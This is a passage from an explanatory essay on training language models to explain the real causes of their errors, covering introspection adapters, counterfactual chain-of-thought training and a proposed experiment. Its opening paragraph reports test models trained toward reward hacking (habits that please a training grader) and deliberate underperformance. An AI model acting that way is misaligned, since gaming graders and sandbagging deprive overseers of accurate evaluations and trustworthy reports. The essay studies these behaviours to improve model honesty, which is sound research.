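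These are reports of what a model tends to do, and the adapter was worse at getting models to report why they do it. One test model had learned 52 habits that all served the aim of scoring well with the system that graded it in training. The model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the aim. The adapter also produced false reports. With it, models trained to underperform deliberately said they did so in 33.0% of replies, but comparable models without that training also said so in 15.8% of replies.

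*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) came closer to training on the causes of individual answers. Its method added cues to questions, such as a professor's opinion, and had a second model read the chain of thought and predict what the answer would be without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model under training rewrote its reasoning to make the cue's influence clear and learned from the rewritten version. The method also penalised reasoning that attributed the answer to a cue that had not affected it.

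The researchers trained on six cues and kept six others for testing. They combined two rates into one score:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that blamed the cue every time would score zero. Training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. Predictions improved by only about 2 points on more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance. The gains also did not extend to cues that argued against an option instead of for one. That is a small change in the type of cause, much smaller than the difference between a professor's opinion and a false association in the weights.

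### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by training a model on explanations of factual errors whose causes they have traced, then asking it to explain new errors with different kinds of causes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The experimenters would need errors with several kinds of causes. Some could come from a false sentence in the prompt, or from misleading names like the "max" and "min" that confused Gemma. Others could come from features that make a model answer because a name is familiar, as in the Karpathy case. For each error, they would remove the suspected cause and check that the error went away while similar correct answers stayed the same. They would then train the model to name the cause when a user corrected it and asked for a reason.

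Researchers would leave some kinds of cause out of the training and use them only for the test, such as false dates from documents added in fine-tuning, or miscounted letters. They would compare the model with a second model that had learned from the same examples but had to explain the first model's errors from the conversation alone. If the two did equally well, the training would have taught general knowledge about errors, which may be useful but would give the first model no advantage in explaining itself.

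The test should also include the pairs proposed earlier, identical conversations in which the same wrong answer had different internal causes. An assistant that had learned to explain its errors without drawing on their actual causes would give the same reason for both. The experimenters would have to repeat their interventions on the trained model, since training might change which errors it makes or why it makes them. Correct answers that the user calls wrong would again serve as a control.

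The main obstacle is probably tracing enough errors to their causes. Lindsey and colleagues' method gives little insight into most prompts, and the easier method of editing prompts can only find causes that are in the prompt. But the explanations used for training may not all have to be correct. In one hint experiment, Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong, and the model still learned to describe its own current behaviour when at least 70% were right.

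The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes two systems that explain hallucinations. HuDEx gives reasons for judging a text to be a hallucination, and FENCE criticises individual claims. Such systems can explain why 1859 is wrong without finding out why the assistant wrote it.

Existing results give little reason to expect that training on some causes of error will transfer easily to other kinds. Without that transfer, an assistant trained only on errors caused by the prompt might learn to blame the prompt even for a false date it had learned from an inaccurate training document. The adapters are the main reason for optimism, since they worked on unfamiliar habits and improved with larger models and more varied training.
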